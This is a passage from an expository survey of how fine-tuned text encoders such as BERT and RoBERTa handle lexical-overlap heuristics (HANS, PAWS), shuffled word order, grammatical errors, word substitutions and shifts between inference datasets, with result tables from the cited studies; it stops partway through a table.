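A model trained on MNLI assigns probabilities to entailment, neutral and contradiction. McCoy and colleagues take the most probable label and count both neutral and contradiction as non-entailment. Adding the neutral and contradiction probabilities can give a different answer. If a model gives 40% to entailment and 30% to each of the others, taking the most probable label yields entailment, while adding yields non-entailment. In practice the choice made little difference, because the models nearly always put more than half of the probability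 on one label. Merging neutral and contradiction before training also gave similar results.

### The scores of four models

McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MNLI: the smaller version of BERT and three older models, Decomposable Attention, ESIM and SPINN. SPINN receives a parse tree, a diagram of the sentence's grammatical structure, and combines the words phrase by phrase. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

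| Model | MNLI | Entailed: overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

BERT gets about 97% of the entailed pairs right and about 12% of the others, so its overall accuracy on HANS is about 55%. The other three models score between 50% and 51% overall. All four come close to the results of a program that always answers "entailment", which would get all of the entailed pairs right and none of the others, for an average of 50%. The averages alone are misleading, because a program that picked one of MNLI's three labels at random would also average 50%, with a third of the entailed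 pairs right and two thirds of the others.

BERT's exact score varies. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, fine-tuned the same version of BERT on MNLI three times and got averages of 98.5% on the entailed pairs and 29.3% on the others. Scores can vary this much between copies of one model when only the random settings of the training run change. The gap between the two halves is still very large.

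BERT's scores do not fit the nesting of the rules very well. A model that had adopted the subsequence rule should also fail on the constituent pairs, which are a special case, yet BERT scores 16% on those and 4% on the subsequence pairs. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the particular subsequence sentences they chose may be harder, or that BERT may follow the broad rule but make exceptions for certain constructions. This question does not arise for Decomposable Attention, which ignores word order and so must treat every pair as a case of overlap.

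SPINN's scores on the subsequence and constituent pairs are low, but higher than those of ESIM and Decomposable Attention, which were trained on the same data. McCoy and colleagues infer that MNLI contains some evidence against the heuristics, and that a model which works with grammatical structure can use it. The differences are only a few points on most patterns, so they support this inference weakly. BERT's advantage on the overlap pairs is harder to explain, because BERT differs from the others in both its design and the amount of text it was trained on.

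### The constructions BERT got wrong

BERT's 12% is an average over 15 constructions, and on some of them it did much better than on others.

| Heuristic | Premise | Hypothesis (not entailed) | BERT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0 |
| Overlap | The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0 |
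| Overlap | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. | The banker called the tourists. | 18 |
| Overlap | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 25 |
| Overlap | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | 39 |
| Subsequence | The senators paid in the office danced. | The senators paid in the office. | 0 |
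| Subsequence | The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor. | The senator saw the actor. | 1 |
| Subsequence | The managers heard the secretary resigned. | The managers heard the secretary. | 2 |
| Subsequence | The managers near the scientist shouted. | The scientist shouted. | 6 |
| Subsequence | Before the actors presented the doctors arrived. | The actors presented the doctors. | 10 |
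| Constituent | Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned. | The doctors resigned. | 0 |
| Constituent | The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author. | The athletes saw the author. | 1 |
| Constituent | Probably the artists saw the authors. | The artists saw the authors. | 8 |
| Constituent | The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker. | The lawyer saw the banker. | 22 |
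| Constituent | Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. | The senators ran. | 50 |

Many of these constructions have a counterpart among the entailed pairs, and comparing BERT's scores on the two is more informative than either score alone. BERT labels every valid conversion from passive to active as entailed ("The authors were supported by the tourists" to "The tourists supported the authors"), but it also labels every invalid one as entailed, so its answers on these pairs don't depend on who did what to whom.

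BERT does somewhat better with prepositional phrases. It accepts all the valid pairs, such as the premise "The tourists by the actor called the authors" with the hypothesis "The tourists called the authors", and rejects a quarter of the invalid ones. The hypotheses in both groups use only words from the premise, so BERT must be responding in part to how the words are arranged.

The 39% on conjunctions overstates how well BERT distinguishes non-entailed pairs from entailed ones. Conjunction is the only construction where BERT also makes many errors on entailed pairs, getting 77% right, against 98% or more on each of the other 14 entailed constructions. Since it also answers "entailment" to 61% of the non-entailed conjunction pairs, it separates the two kinds by only 16 points. The rest of the 39% arises because BERT answers "entailment" less often to these sentences in general, whether or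 not the pair is entailed.

The constituent pairs instead depend mostly on the meaning of one word, such as "or", "probably" or "said", and hardly at all on word order. BERT treats "or" almost exactly like "and", answering "entailment" to 99% of the pairs with "or". It distinguishes more between "said that", where it rejects 22% of the pairs, and verbs like "knew that", where it correctly accepts 99%.

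BERT does best on clauses under "if", "unless" and similar expressions, scoring 50% in the detailed results (49% in the paper's text). Part of this may be luck. A quarter of these premises begin with "whether or not", and the negation rule gives the right answer there because "not" is missing from the hypothesis. BERT also never rejects the other half of a conditional, so from "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", it always concludes that the lawyer danced. This suggests that it has probably not learned what a conditional means, though it may have learned that a clause directly after certain words is doubtful.

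### Is the test too hard, or are its labels wrong?

A low score on HANS would mean little if people also failed it, so McCoy and colleagues tested 200 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker labelled 57 HANS pairs and 10 very easy control pairs, such as a sentence paired with itself. The researchers excluded the 105 workers who got a control wrong, and the remaining 95 were right 76% of the time. Three linguists who had not heard of the project each labelled 124 pairs, including the controls, and were right 97% of the time.

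HANS is hard for people working quickly. The workers whose answers counted spent about nine seconds on each pair. Their accuracy was 76%, and it might well have been lower without the strict filter. McCoy and colleagues note that Nangia and Bowman had measured 92% accuracy on MNLI in the same population. But the workers' errors were very different from BERT's. They got 75% of the entailed pairs right and 77% of the others. If they had relied on shared words, they would have done far better on the entailed pairs. People who knew about half of the answers and guessed the rest would get roughly these scores.

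Some HANS sentences are known to lead people to the same wrong answers as the heuristics. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment by Christianson and colleagues (2001) in which people read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", and some of them later said that Jerry had played the violin. The HANS premise "Before the actors presented the doctors arrived" can mislead readers in the same way, and most writers would put a comma after "presented". BERT's 10% on that construction is therefore weak evidence of a defect that people don't share. The same explanation doesn't cover its 0% on "The senators mentioned the artist", which is a plain five-word sentence. BERT also gets nearly all of HANS right once its training data include similar examples, so it can learn to handle these constructions.

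The experts' 97% suggests that the labels are mostly sound under careful reading, although a few are open to dispute. For example, HANS labels "The actor slept" as entailed by "Before the actor slept, the senator ran", but "before" does not always imply that the later event happened. If a guard caught a prisoner before he escaped, the prisoner may never have escaped. *NPI licensing in temporal clauses* (Condoravdi, 2010) gives an account of "before" that allows for both readings. This can't explain BERT's failures, because the doubtful label is "entailed", which BERT also predicts. "Before" is also only one of seven connecting words in that template.

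BERT's scores of 22% on "said that" and 8% on "probably" may partly reflect a different standard of inference. MNLI's workers judged what a reader would normally conclude, which is looser than logical entailment. A trusting reader who is told that the tourists said the lawyer saw the banker might conclude that the lawyer did see the banker. This argument does not work for swapped subjects and objects or for the passives, because nobody who reads that the managers helped the senators would normally conclude that the senators helped the managers.

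The other doubt is that BERT might be failing because the sentences are odd. Templates produce stilted English, and "The lawyer by the actor ran" is unlike anything in a telephone conversation or a travel guide. Rajaee and colleagues tested this possibility indirectly, on sentences that people wrote. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, ran it on all of SNLI, and sorted the pairs by the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. When the premise contained every word of the hypothesis, BERT got 99.7% of the entailed pairs right and 13.3% of the others, very close to its scores in the original HANS experiment. In one such pair, the premise is "The young lady is giving the old man a hug" and the hypothesis is "The young man is giving the old man a hug". Pairs like this are rare in SNLI, so mistaken labels could make up more of this group than of the dataset as a whole. Still, the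 templates alone are unlikely to have caused the failure.

The same experiment also shows that the failure is narrow. When at least 80% but not all of the hypothesis's words came from the premise, BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed pairs rose from 13.3% to 83.0%. A single new word, such as "women" where the premise has "men", may be enough for BERT to detect a difference. If so, its bias is more a tendency to answer "entailment" when the hypothesis has no new words than a general preference for similar sentences. The bias reversed when less than a fifth of the words, but at least one, were shared. BERT then got 96.7% of the non-entailed pairs right but only 55.5% of the entailed ones. HANS contains no pairs of that sort, so a model could pass it and still reject a valid inference because the hypothesis uses different words.

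## Do fine-tuned encoders notice when the words are reordered?

A model can fail on an edited sentence in two ways. It can keep its answer when the edit changes the correct label, as BERT did on almost every HANS pair with a swapped subject and object, or it can change its answer when the correct label stays the same. Researchers have tested for the first failure mainly by reordering words, which is a syntactic edit. They have tested for the second mainly by replacing words, which is a lexical edit, or by adding small grammatical mistakes, some of which are syntactic.

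### Pairs with the same words and different meanings

HANS generates its sentences from templates. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) tests for the same weakness using sentences from real text and a different task, paraphrase identification, in which the model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. Quora Question Pairs, a common training set for this task, contains about 400,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora. Only about 1,000 of these pairs have exactly the same words in a different order, and 80% of those are paraphrases, so a model trained on the set has few examples from which to learn that word order matters.

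Zhang and colleagues wrote a program to make pairs that break this pattern. It tags each word with its part of speech and marks the names of people, places and organisations. It then uses the sequence of tags as a template and refills it with the sentence's own words, putting place names only where there were place names before. For example, "Flights from New York to Florida" becomes "Flights from Florida to New York". A language model scores the results for naturalness, and the program keeps the best new arrangement if it scores nearly as well as the original. Only about 3% of the source sentences gave a usable result.

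Annotators then corrected or rejected the generated sentences, and five people judged whether each pair was a paraphrase. Human judgement was necessary because a swap does not always change the meaning. About a third of the swapped Quora pairs were still paraphrases. Some pairs were hard even for people to judge, such as a question about why 20th-century music is so different from 21st-century music and the same question with the centuries swapped. Zhang and colleagues kept only pairs on which at least four of the five people agreed.

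Swapping words in Wikipedia sentences produced paraphrases only 12% of the time. To balance that part of the dataset, Zhang and colleagues added pairs made by back-translation, which translates a sentence into German and back. This tends to move phrases without changing the meaning. For example, "The team also toured in Australia in 1953" becomes "In 1953, the team also toured in Australia". About 95% of the back-translated pairs were paraphrases. Back-translation can also replace words, so some PAWS pairs differ in more than syntax.

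The table shows accuracy in per cent on the Quora part of PAWS, which contains only swaps, before and after about 12,000 PAWS pairs were added to the training data.

| Model | Ordinary Quora test | PAWS, before | PAWS, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words and word pairs only | 83.2 | 29.0 | 30.0 |
| Decomposable Attention | 87.8 | 33.3 | 67.4 |
| ESIM | 85.3 | 38.9 | 66.5 |
| DIIN | 89.2 | 32.8 | 83.8 |
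| BERT | 90.5 | 33.5 | 85.0 |

About 31% of these pairs are paraphrases, so a program that always answered "paraphrase" would score about 31%, and one that always answered "not a paraphrase" would score about 69%. Before the extra training, BERT did hardly better than the lower figure. Judged against the higher one, Decomposable Attention and ESIM had still not learned the task after the training, while BERT and DIIN had learned a good deal of it. BERT's accuracy on the ordinary Quora test was 90.5% both before and after, so the improvement did not show up on that test.

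Some of what the models learned carries over to other text. Zhang and colleagues tested this for DIIN using the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model ranks paraphrases above other pairs. On the Wikipedia pairs, DIIN scored 46.0 without PAWS training, 70.5 after training on the Quora pairs and 92.9 after training on Wikipedia pairs.

### Shuffling whole sentences

The sentences in PAWS are still grammatical, but three other groups scrambled the word order of theirs. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT and two close relatives, RoBERTa and ALBERT, on tasks from GLUE. RoBERTa has the same basic design as BERT but was pretrained for longer on more text. For each model and task, they kept only examples the model got right, with equal numbers of both labels, and then shuffled the words of one sentence in each example. The table shows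 the percentage of answers that still matched the original label, averaged over the three models.

| Task | Question for the model | Single words shuffled | Three-word chunks shuffled | Two nouns swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is the sentence grammatical? | 50.7 | 56.4 | 71.8 |
| RTE | Does the premise entail the hypothesis? | 75.7 | 85.2 | 85.9 |
| QQP | Do two Quora questions mean the same? | 83.2 | 89.0 | 86.9 |
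| MRPC | Are two sentences paraphrases? | 83.9 | 89.4 | 96.5 |
| SST-2 | Is a film review positive? | 84.0 | 90.6 | 97.8 |
| QNLI | Does the text answer the question? | 89.4 | 95.3 | 94.3 |

These percentages run from about 50 to 100, because a model that rejected every scrambled sentence would still be counted right on the half of the examples already labelled "no". Pham and colleagues convert a score $p$ into a sensitivity $s = (100 - p)/50$, which is 0 for a model that never reacts to shuffling and 1 for a model that falls to chance. The sensitivity is 0.99 for CoLA, 0.49 for RTE and 0.21 for QNLI. On QQP, the raw score implies that even if the models kept every "no", they still labelled at least 66% of the true duplicates as duplicates after one question had been scrambled.

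CoLA shows that these encoders can react to word order when the task depends on it. The noun swaps are harder to interpret, because swapping two nouns in a film review rarely turns praise into criticism. Most of the 97.8% on SST-2 is therefore probably correct behaviour.

### Scoring a set of permutations

A single shuffle may happen to be easy or hard. Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, made 100 permutations of every inference pair, scrambling both premise and hypothesis so that no word kept its place. For each pair they computed the share of permutations to which the model gave the correct label of the original pair:

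$$\mathrm{Pr}_i = \frac{\text{permutations of pair } i \text{ with the correct label}}{\text{all permutations of pair } i}.$$

They then summarised these shares with scores they call permutation acceptance. $\Omega_{\max}$ is the percentage of pairs with at least one accepted permutation, and $\Omega_{\mathrm{rand}}$ is the percentage with more than a third of their permutations accepted. $P^c$ is the average share for pairs the model got right in their normal order. $P^f$ is the average share for pairs it originally got wrong, counting only those with at least one accepted permutation.

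Suppose there are four pairs with five permutations each. The model gets pairs A, B and C right in their normal order and D wrong. It correctly labels five permutations of A, three of B, one of C and one of D, or 100%, 60%, 20% and 20%. Ordinary accuracy is 75%. All four pairs have at least one correctly labelled permutation, but only A and B have shares above one third. $P^c$ is the average share for A, B and C, the pairs the model got right in their normal order, which is 60%. The table compares this example with two models trained on MNLI and tested on its matched set (all figures in %).

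| Score | Worked example | RoBERTa, larger version | InferSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in normal order | 75 | 90.6 | 65.8 |
| $\Omega_{\max}$ | 100 | 98.7 | 90.4 |
| $\Omega_{\mathrm{rand}}$ | 50 | 79.4 | 71.2 |
| $P^c$ | 60 | 70.7 | 84.2 |
| $P^f$ | 20 | 38.3 | 35.9 |

The 98.7% figure is the most striking but the least informative. A program that picked labels at random would have an $\Omega_{\max}$ of 100%, because its probability of missing the correct label on all 100 permutations is $(2/3)^{100}$, which is practically zero. Nobody could use the result to improve a classifier either, since finding the accepted permutation requires knowing the correct label. $\Omega_{\mathrm{rand}}$ is better evidence, because a random guesser would score only about 50% on it.

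$P^c$ is even more useful, because a model that used only the set of words would have a $P^c$ of 100% and no accepted permutations among the pairs it had got wrong. InferSent is closer to this than RoBERTa, but neither fits it. Combining RoBERTa's figures gives an overall accuracy of between 64% and 68% on scrambled pairs, compared with 90.6% in normal order. So RoBERTa loses accuracy when the words are out of order, but stays far above the roughly one third expected from guessing.

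Fragments of the original order may explain part of what remains. Acceptance rose with the number of neighbouring word pairs that survived the shuffle, but even when almost none survived, it was still 66% for the transformers, the family that includes BERT and RoBERTa. The transformers' acceptance also rose when words landed next to the parts of speech that usually surround them, while that of InferSent and the other older networks did not. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the transformers may partly reconstruct the sentence from these local patterns. Results were similar in Chinese, where RoBERTa's $P^c$ was 72.6%.

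### Is there a right answer for a scrambled sentence?

Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, argue that a shuffled hypothesis has no correct label because it is not a sentence, and so can't be entailed, contradicted or neutral. They would expect a reliable model to choose a label at random, with low confidence. Instead, when they shuffled MNLI hypotheses until no two neighbouring words were still together, the smaller version of RoBERTa kept its original prediction 79.4% of the time. Sorting the words alphabetically gave 79.1%. Across all their ways of destroying a hypothesis, the model gave its chosen label an average probability of 94.6%.

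Pham and colleagues would instead have the model choose the negative label, such as "not duplicate", where the task has one. Sinha and colleagues consider it sensible either to answer "neutral" every time, because a meaningless string implies nothing, or to spread the probability evenly over the three labels.

Scrambling a sentence often doesn't destroy its meaning, although all these proposals assume that it does. One of the hypotheses that RoBERTa accepted reads "bars restaurants are There and to close boats". Its only likely original is "There are boats close to bars and restaurants", and a reader who had to pick a label would do well to judge that sentence. Scrambling "The doctor visited the lawyer" is different, because the words fit two equally plausible sentences. Pham and colleagues themselves cite research by Gibson and colleagues (2013) in which people disregarded word order when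 one reading was much more plausible than the other.

Mechanical Turk workers marked 94% of Gupta and colleagues' shuffled sentences as meaningless. When asked to label damaged inference pairs, they were right 35% of the time, compared with 77% for normal pairs. But that test pooled nine kinds of damage, including deleting half the words and reducing the hypothesis to a single word, so it probably understates how well people cope with shuffling alone.

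Sinha and colleagues gave two inference experts 200 scrambled pairs, all chosen because RoBERTa had labelled them correctly. The experts got 58% and 38% right. On the half that RoBERTa also got right in normal order, the better expert scored 65%, not far below the 71% that RoBERTa averaged on such pairs without this selection. With only two experts, whose scores differ this much, the experiment can't establish how humans in general compare with RoBERTa.

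Keeping the old label on a scrambled sentence is therefore weak evidence of a defect. The model's high confidence is harder to justify, since even a good guess about a scrambled sentence should be less certain than a prediction about the original. PAWS and the swaps in HANS are better evidence of insensitivity to order, because the edited sentence has a clear meaning and the old label is definitely wrong.

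The models can learn to recognise scrambled text. Gupta and colleagues added a fourth label, "invalid", and trained RoBERTa on both damaged and normal examples. It then identified 97.1% of the damaged MNLI examples, but its accuracy on normal ones fell by about two points. Sinha and colleagues trained the larger RoBERTa to be uncertain about scrambled pairs, which cut $\Omega_{\max}$ on MNLI from 98.4% to 32.8% without reducing ordinary accuracy. *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023) also uses an "invalid" label, and reports that models trained this way on MNLI can flag scrambled pairs in ANLI, a harder inference dataset not used in their training.

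### Why ignoring order costs so little

Gupta and colleagues also reversed their experiment. They fine-tuned RoBERTa only on examples with one sentence of each pair shuffled, then tested it on normal ones. On MNLI it reached about 97% of the accuracy of a model trained on normal text, so the labels in MNLI can be learned almost as well without the word order of the hypothesis. RoBERTa could still have known something about word order, because the other sentence in each pair was intact and it had seen plenty of normal text in pretraining. *NLI Data Sanity Check*, a 2021 paper by Talman and colleagues, similarly assesses how corrupting inference data affects a model's performance.

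Pham and colleagues found part of the mechanism in RoBERTa. In each layer, attention heads determine how much each word's new vector draws on each other word. The smaller RoBERTa has 144 heads, and 15 of them linked similar words in QNLI's question and text, such as "manage" and "managed", regardless of their positions. On examples the model had got right, switching off these 15 heads reduced accuracy from 100% to 75.5%, where chance is 50%. Switching off 15 random heads reduced it only to 97.0%. Matching words across the two texts therefore accounts for about half of the model's accuracy above chance on these examples, and the matches remain when the words are shuffled.

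In another experiment, they trained RoBERTa to detect sentences with two words swapped, then fine-tuned it on the GLUE tasks. This made it about 1.5 to 2 times as sensitive to shuffling. Average accuracy on the ordinary tests changed very little, ranging from a loss of 0.3 points on SST-2 to a gain of 1.0 on RTE. Much as with BERT and PAWS, a model can become considerably more sensitive to word order with little change in its standard scores.

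### Edits that should not change the answer

Non-native speakers often write sentences that are clear despite their mistakes. In *On the Robustness of Language Encoders against Grammatical Errors*, Yin, Long and colleagues (2020) collected the mistakes that teachers had marked in student essays in Singapore and wrote a program that adds similar ones to clean text. On MNLI, the program altered only the hypothesis, and only in pairs that the model had already labelled correctly.

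When the program placed errors at random, following their frequency in the essays, about 14% of the words changed. BERT then gave a wrong answer to 6.6% of the pairs, RoBERTa to 5.7% and InferSent to 8.3%. Yin and colleagues also searched for the most damaging errors. The search ranks the words by how much deleting each one lowers the probability of the model's answer. It then works down the list, making whichever error lowers that probability most at each word, until the answer changes or 15% of the words have been altered. These errors made BERT fail on 28.8% of the pairs and RoBERTa on 20.7%, with about 10% of the words changed. The random test better indicates how BERT would handle an ordinary learner's text, while the search shows how much harm a few unlucky mistakes could do.

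The next table groups the eight kinds of error as Yin and colleagues do, but uses "lexical" for the kinds they call semantic. The last column shows how often each kind occurred in successful searches against BERT on MNLI. The examples are illustrations.

| Error | Example | Kind | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word choice | "a big house" → "a grown house" | lexical | 1,129 |
| Subject-verb agreement | "he walks" → "he walk" | syntactic | 538 |
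| Article | "a dog" → "the dog" | both | 270 |
| Verb form | "she left" → "she leaving" | both | 231 |
| Preposition | "at school" → "on school" | both | 178 |
| Noun number | "two dogs" → "two dog" | lexical | 128 |
| Link word | "but" → "because" | lexical | 70 |
| Position of an adverb | "very tall" → "tall very" | syntactic | 62 |

Word choice accounts for 43% of these errors, but the search also had the most options there, with up to ten WordNet synonyms per word. Some of those synonyms belong to a different sense of the word, and replacing "but" with "because" can change what a sentence implies. In such cases the model may have been right to change its answer. Agreement errors, the second most common kind, are clearer evidence because "he walk" means the same as "he walks". The low count for adverbs is weak evidence about word order in general, since the program could only swap an adverb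 with a neighbouring adjective, participle or modal verb.

Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze (2025), in *MERGE*, designed a test that avoids both bad grammar and doubtful synonyms. They take a noun, verb or adjective that occurs in both premise and hypothesis and replace it in both with the same new word. For example, "A boy is kicking a ball" entails "A boy is moving", and the same reasoning applies when "man" replaces "boy" in both sentences. The syntax, sentence length and amount of word overlap stay the same, so a model can still use its shortcuts. Encoders such as BERT generate the new words, and a word is accepted only if an encoder assigns it at least as high a probability in that position as the original. One of the researchers checked 100 new pairs from each of three test sets, judged between 91% and 100% to be good, and found none in which the replacement had altered the inference.

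When each new pair was scored separately, the models did about as well as on the originals. Zgreabăn and colleagues therefore grouped the pairs, with 20 versions of an original for each kind of word replaced, and counted an original as solved only if the model got a required share of its versions right. Two models can both be right on 90% of all versions and still score differently under this rule. If all 20 versions must be right, a model that gets every version right for nine originals in ten and none for the tenth scores 90%, while a model that gets 18 of 20 right for every original scores zero.

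Most models, including two large language models from 2024, matched their accuracy on the originals only when the share of versions they had to get right was about half or less. Above roughly 60%, they scored significantly lower than on the originals. This drop shows that their answers depend partly on the particular words in a sentence, such as "boy", "man" or "ball". The crossing point of about one half doesn't measure how strong that dependence is, because a model that wavered on only 1% of the originals could cross there too. This is because the average of the grouped scores over all possible thresholds equals the accuracy on single versions, which here was close to the accuracy on the originals. A better measure of inconsistency is how far the score falls when nearly every version must be right. At these strict thresholds, replacing verbs generally lowered scores more than replacing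 nouns or adjectives.

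## How much accuracy is lost on ordinary text from another source?

Few users will give a classifier shuffled words or swapped subjects, but many will give it text from a source its training data did not cover. The loss in accuracy on such text ranges from nothing to more than 30 percentage points. It tends to be small when only the subject matter changes, and large when the new dataset's builders also produced or labelled its examples differently.

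### Training on one inference dataset and testing on another

BERT's accuracy drops by only about one point on MNLI's unseen genres. In *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018) tested a bigger change, from one dataset to another. They trained six models on SNLI, MNLI or both, and tested them on SNLI, MNLI's matched set and SICK, a set of 9,840 pairs made by applying rules to captions of photographs and videos. The table gives accuracy in per cent for ESIM and the smaller version of BERT.

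| Training data | Test data | ESIM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | SNLI | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| SNLI | MNLI | 59.2 | 75.5 |
| SNLI | SICK | 54.3 | 56.9 |
| MNLI | MNLI | 76.8 | 84.0 |
| MNLI | SNLI | 66.4 | 80.4 |
| MNLI | SICK | 47.9 | 55.0 |
| both | SNLI | 87.5 | 90.6 |
| both | SICK | 54.5 | 59.1 |

After training on up to 940,000 pairs, BERT does almost no better on SICK than a program that always gives the most common label, which would score about 57%.

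Talman and Chatzikyriakidis compare each result with the same model's score on the dataset it was trained on. By that measure, BERT loses 14.9 points going from SNLI to MNLI but only 3.6 going from MNLI to SNLI, and they conclude that training on several genres helps. But SNLI is also the easier test, as they point out themselves. To separate the two effects, write $A(s,t)$ for the accuracy of a model trained on $s$ and tested on $t$. Their measure is $A(s,s) - A(s,t)$, which changes the test. The alternative,

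$$A(t,t) - A(s,t),$$

keeps the test fixed and changes only the training data. Calculated this way from the table, BERT loses 8.5 points on MNLI's test by training on SNLI instead, and 10.0 points on SNLI's test by training on MNLI instead. The apparent advantage of MNLI's many genres disappears. ESIM's losses are 17.6 and 21.6 points, so BERT loses about half as much as ESIM.

### Genre, label conventions and artefacts

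BERT trained on SNLI gets 75.5% on MNLI but only 56.9% on SICK, even though SICK is closer to SNLI in genre. SNLI and SICK both describe everyday scenes in captions, but their builders made the pairs differently. MNLI differs from SNLI mainly in genre, since workers wrote the hypotheses for both under very similar instructions. The results suggest that genre is not the main cause of the lost accuracy. However, some of the gap may reflect the difficulty of SICK itself, and there is no $A(t,t)$ to check this because Talman and Chatzikyriakidis considered SICK too small to train on.

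Models trained on SNLI do worse on SICK partly because the two datasets define contradiction differently. In SNLI, two sentences are contradictory if they can't describe the same scene. SICK's labels are closer to logical contradiction, so two sentences that could both be true of different people needn't contradict each other. For example, one SICK pair describes a young child running over fallen leaves and a young child lying on a gravel road covered with dead leaves. The pair is labelled neutral, but BERT, trained on SNLI, predicted "contradiction", which is correct by SNLI's convention. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis list several errors of this kind.

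Other errors can't be explained this way. BERT answered "contradiction" when the premise was "The man is being knocked off of a horse" and the hypothesis was "Someone is falling off a horse". SICK's labels also follow its convention inconsistently. A sentence pair in which a cowboy and a cowgirl do the same thing is labelled neutral, but a pair in which a blond child and a dark-haired child do the same thing is labelled a contradiction.

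Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also ask whether SNLI and MNLI contain different annotation artefacts, though they did not test this. It seems likely, because "sleeping" signals a contradiction in SNLI's captions but there is little reason for it to do so in a government document. Within MNLI, the workers' habits carry over to the unseen genres, so the gap between matched and mismatched scores reflects much of the effect of new subject matter but very little of the effect of new conventions or artefacts.

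### Smaller losses than earlier networks

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, tested whether BERT and similar models lose less accuracy than older models when the task stays the same but the source of the text changes. They used seven datasets, covering review sentiment, sentence similarity, reading comprehension and inference. To create a shift, they either split one dataset by a recorded attribute, such as a restaurant's cuisine, or paired two datasets for the same task, such as SST-2, which has short film reviews by experts, and IMDb, which has long ones by amateurs.

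The table shows some of the shifts. Each cell gives the score on new examples from the training source, then the score on the other source. The older model is an LSTM, a recurrent network that starts from fixed word vectors. Sentiment scores are percentage accuracies, and similarity scores are correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100.

| Task | Shift | LSTM | BERT | RoBERTa, larger version |
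|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | short to long film reviews | 87.5 → 78.0 | 91.9 → 87.5 | 95.6 → 92.8 |
| Sentiment | long to short film reviews | 89.9 → 63.7 | 91.8 → 87.6 | 94.3 → 91.0 |
| Sentiment | American to Chinese restaurants | 88.0 → 87.2 | 90.8 → 91.0 | 93.0 → 90.8 |
| Similarity | photo to video captions | 75.7 → 38.3 | 91.8 → 89.5 | 94.2 → 94.3 |
| Similarity | headlines to other news sentences | 66.2 → −1.9 | 87.0 → 69.9 | 91.3 → 75.5 |

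The LSTM's 26-point loss on short film reviews is the largest among the older models; a convolutional network lost only 8.0 points. Still, BERT's advantage on film reviews is not simply due to higher starting accuracy. Another version of the LSTM scored 91.3% on long reviews, almost the same as BERT, but only 79.9% on short ones, where BERT scored 87.6%.

On restaurant reviews, most of the older networks also lost little, so the shift was too mild to separate the models. The reading test compares questions on CNN articles with questions on *Daily Mail* articles. BERT lost 6.6 points when trained on CNN and tested on the *Daily Mail*, and gained 3.6 in the other direction, mostly because the *Daily Mail* questions are harder. On the same test questions, BERT scored about 1.5 points lower when trained on the other newspaper than when trained on the one being tested, whichever newspaper that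 was. For an older reading network, the drops were 1.1 and 2.1 points, so here pretraining raised scores but hardly improved robustness.

Hendrycks and colleagues trained BERT for natural language inference on only the telephone conversations in MNLI. It scored 81.4% on new telephone pairs, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations. They report no results for older networks on this shift, so we can't tell whether pretraining kept the change small.

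It is unclear why pretraining helps. Model size does not seem to explain it, as the larger BERT lost 24.7 points from headlines to other news sentences while the smaller one lost 17.1. RoBERTa saw more text in pretraining than BERT and usually lost less accuracy. But the amount of text can't be the whole explanation, because one set of word vectors used by the older models was trained on about 840 billion tokens, while BERT was pretrained on roughly 3 billion.

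BERT's confidence is also better than the LSTM's for detecting unfamiliar input. Hendrycks and colleagues gave film-review classifiers other kinds of text, such as newsgroup posts and captions, and flagged every input on which a model's confidence fell below a threshold set just high enough to catch 95% of the unfamiliar text. On average, this wrongly flagged 33% of film reviews with BERT and 92% with the LSTM, compared with 95% for flagging at random.

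These results are compatible with the remark by Merchant and colleagues about limited generalisation. BERT generalises to new sources well compared with an LSTM, but it falls short of what a model that had learned the task should do. It can lose 17 points between two kinds of news text, and far more when label conventions change. A model that relies on shortcuts may also lose little accuracy on a new genre. Letters probably contain as few counterexamples to the overlap rule as telephone calls do, so a model that follows the rule can do well on both but fail on HANS.

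### Choosing harder test data

If mild shifts can't distinguish between models, the result depends largely on the choice of test data. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* that earlier studies often chose shifts that were too easy. They object that Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) chose the 13 out-of-distribution test datasets in the earlier benchmark *GLUE-X* mainly by popularity. Yuan, Chen and colleagues think test datasets should differ clearly from the training data and be challenging, and they built the BOSS benchmark on this principle, with 20 datasets for five tasks.

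For inference, the training set is MNLI and the other test sets are ANLI, ContractNLI and WANLI. People wrote the ANLI examples to make models fail, so they are not ordinary text. ContractNLI concerns legal contracts, and WANLI consists of pairs that a language model drafted and people revised. The table compares a fine-tuned T5 with two OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023 that were not fine-tuned but received a few MNLI examples in the prompt. Unlike BERT, which is only an encoder, T5 has a second part that writes out the answer. Figures are accuracies in per cent.

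| Test set | T5, fine-tuned | text-davinci-003, prompted | gpt-3.5-turbo, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 89.4 | 71.2 | 68.1 |
| ANLI | 36.2 | 50.9 | 49.5 |
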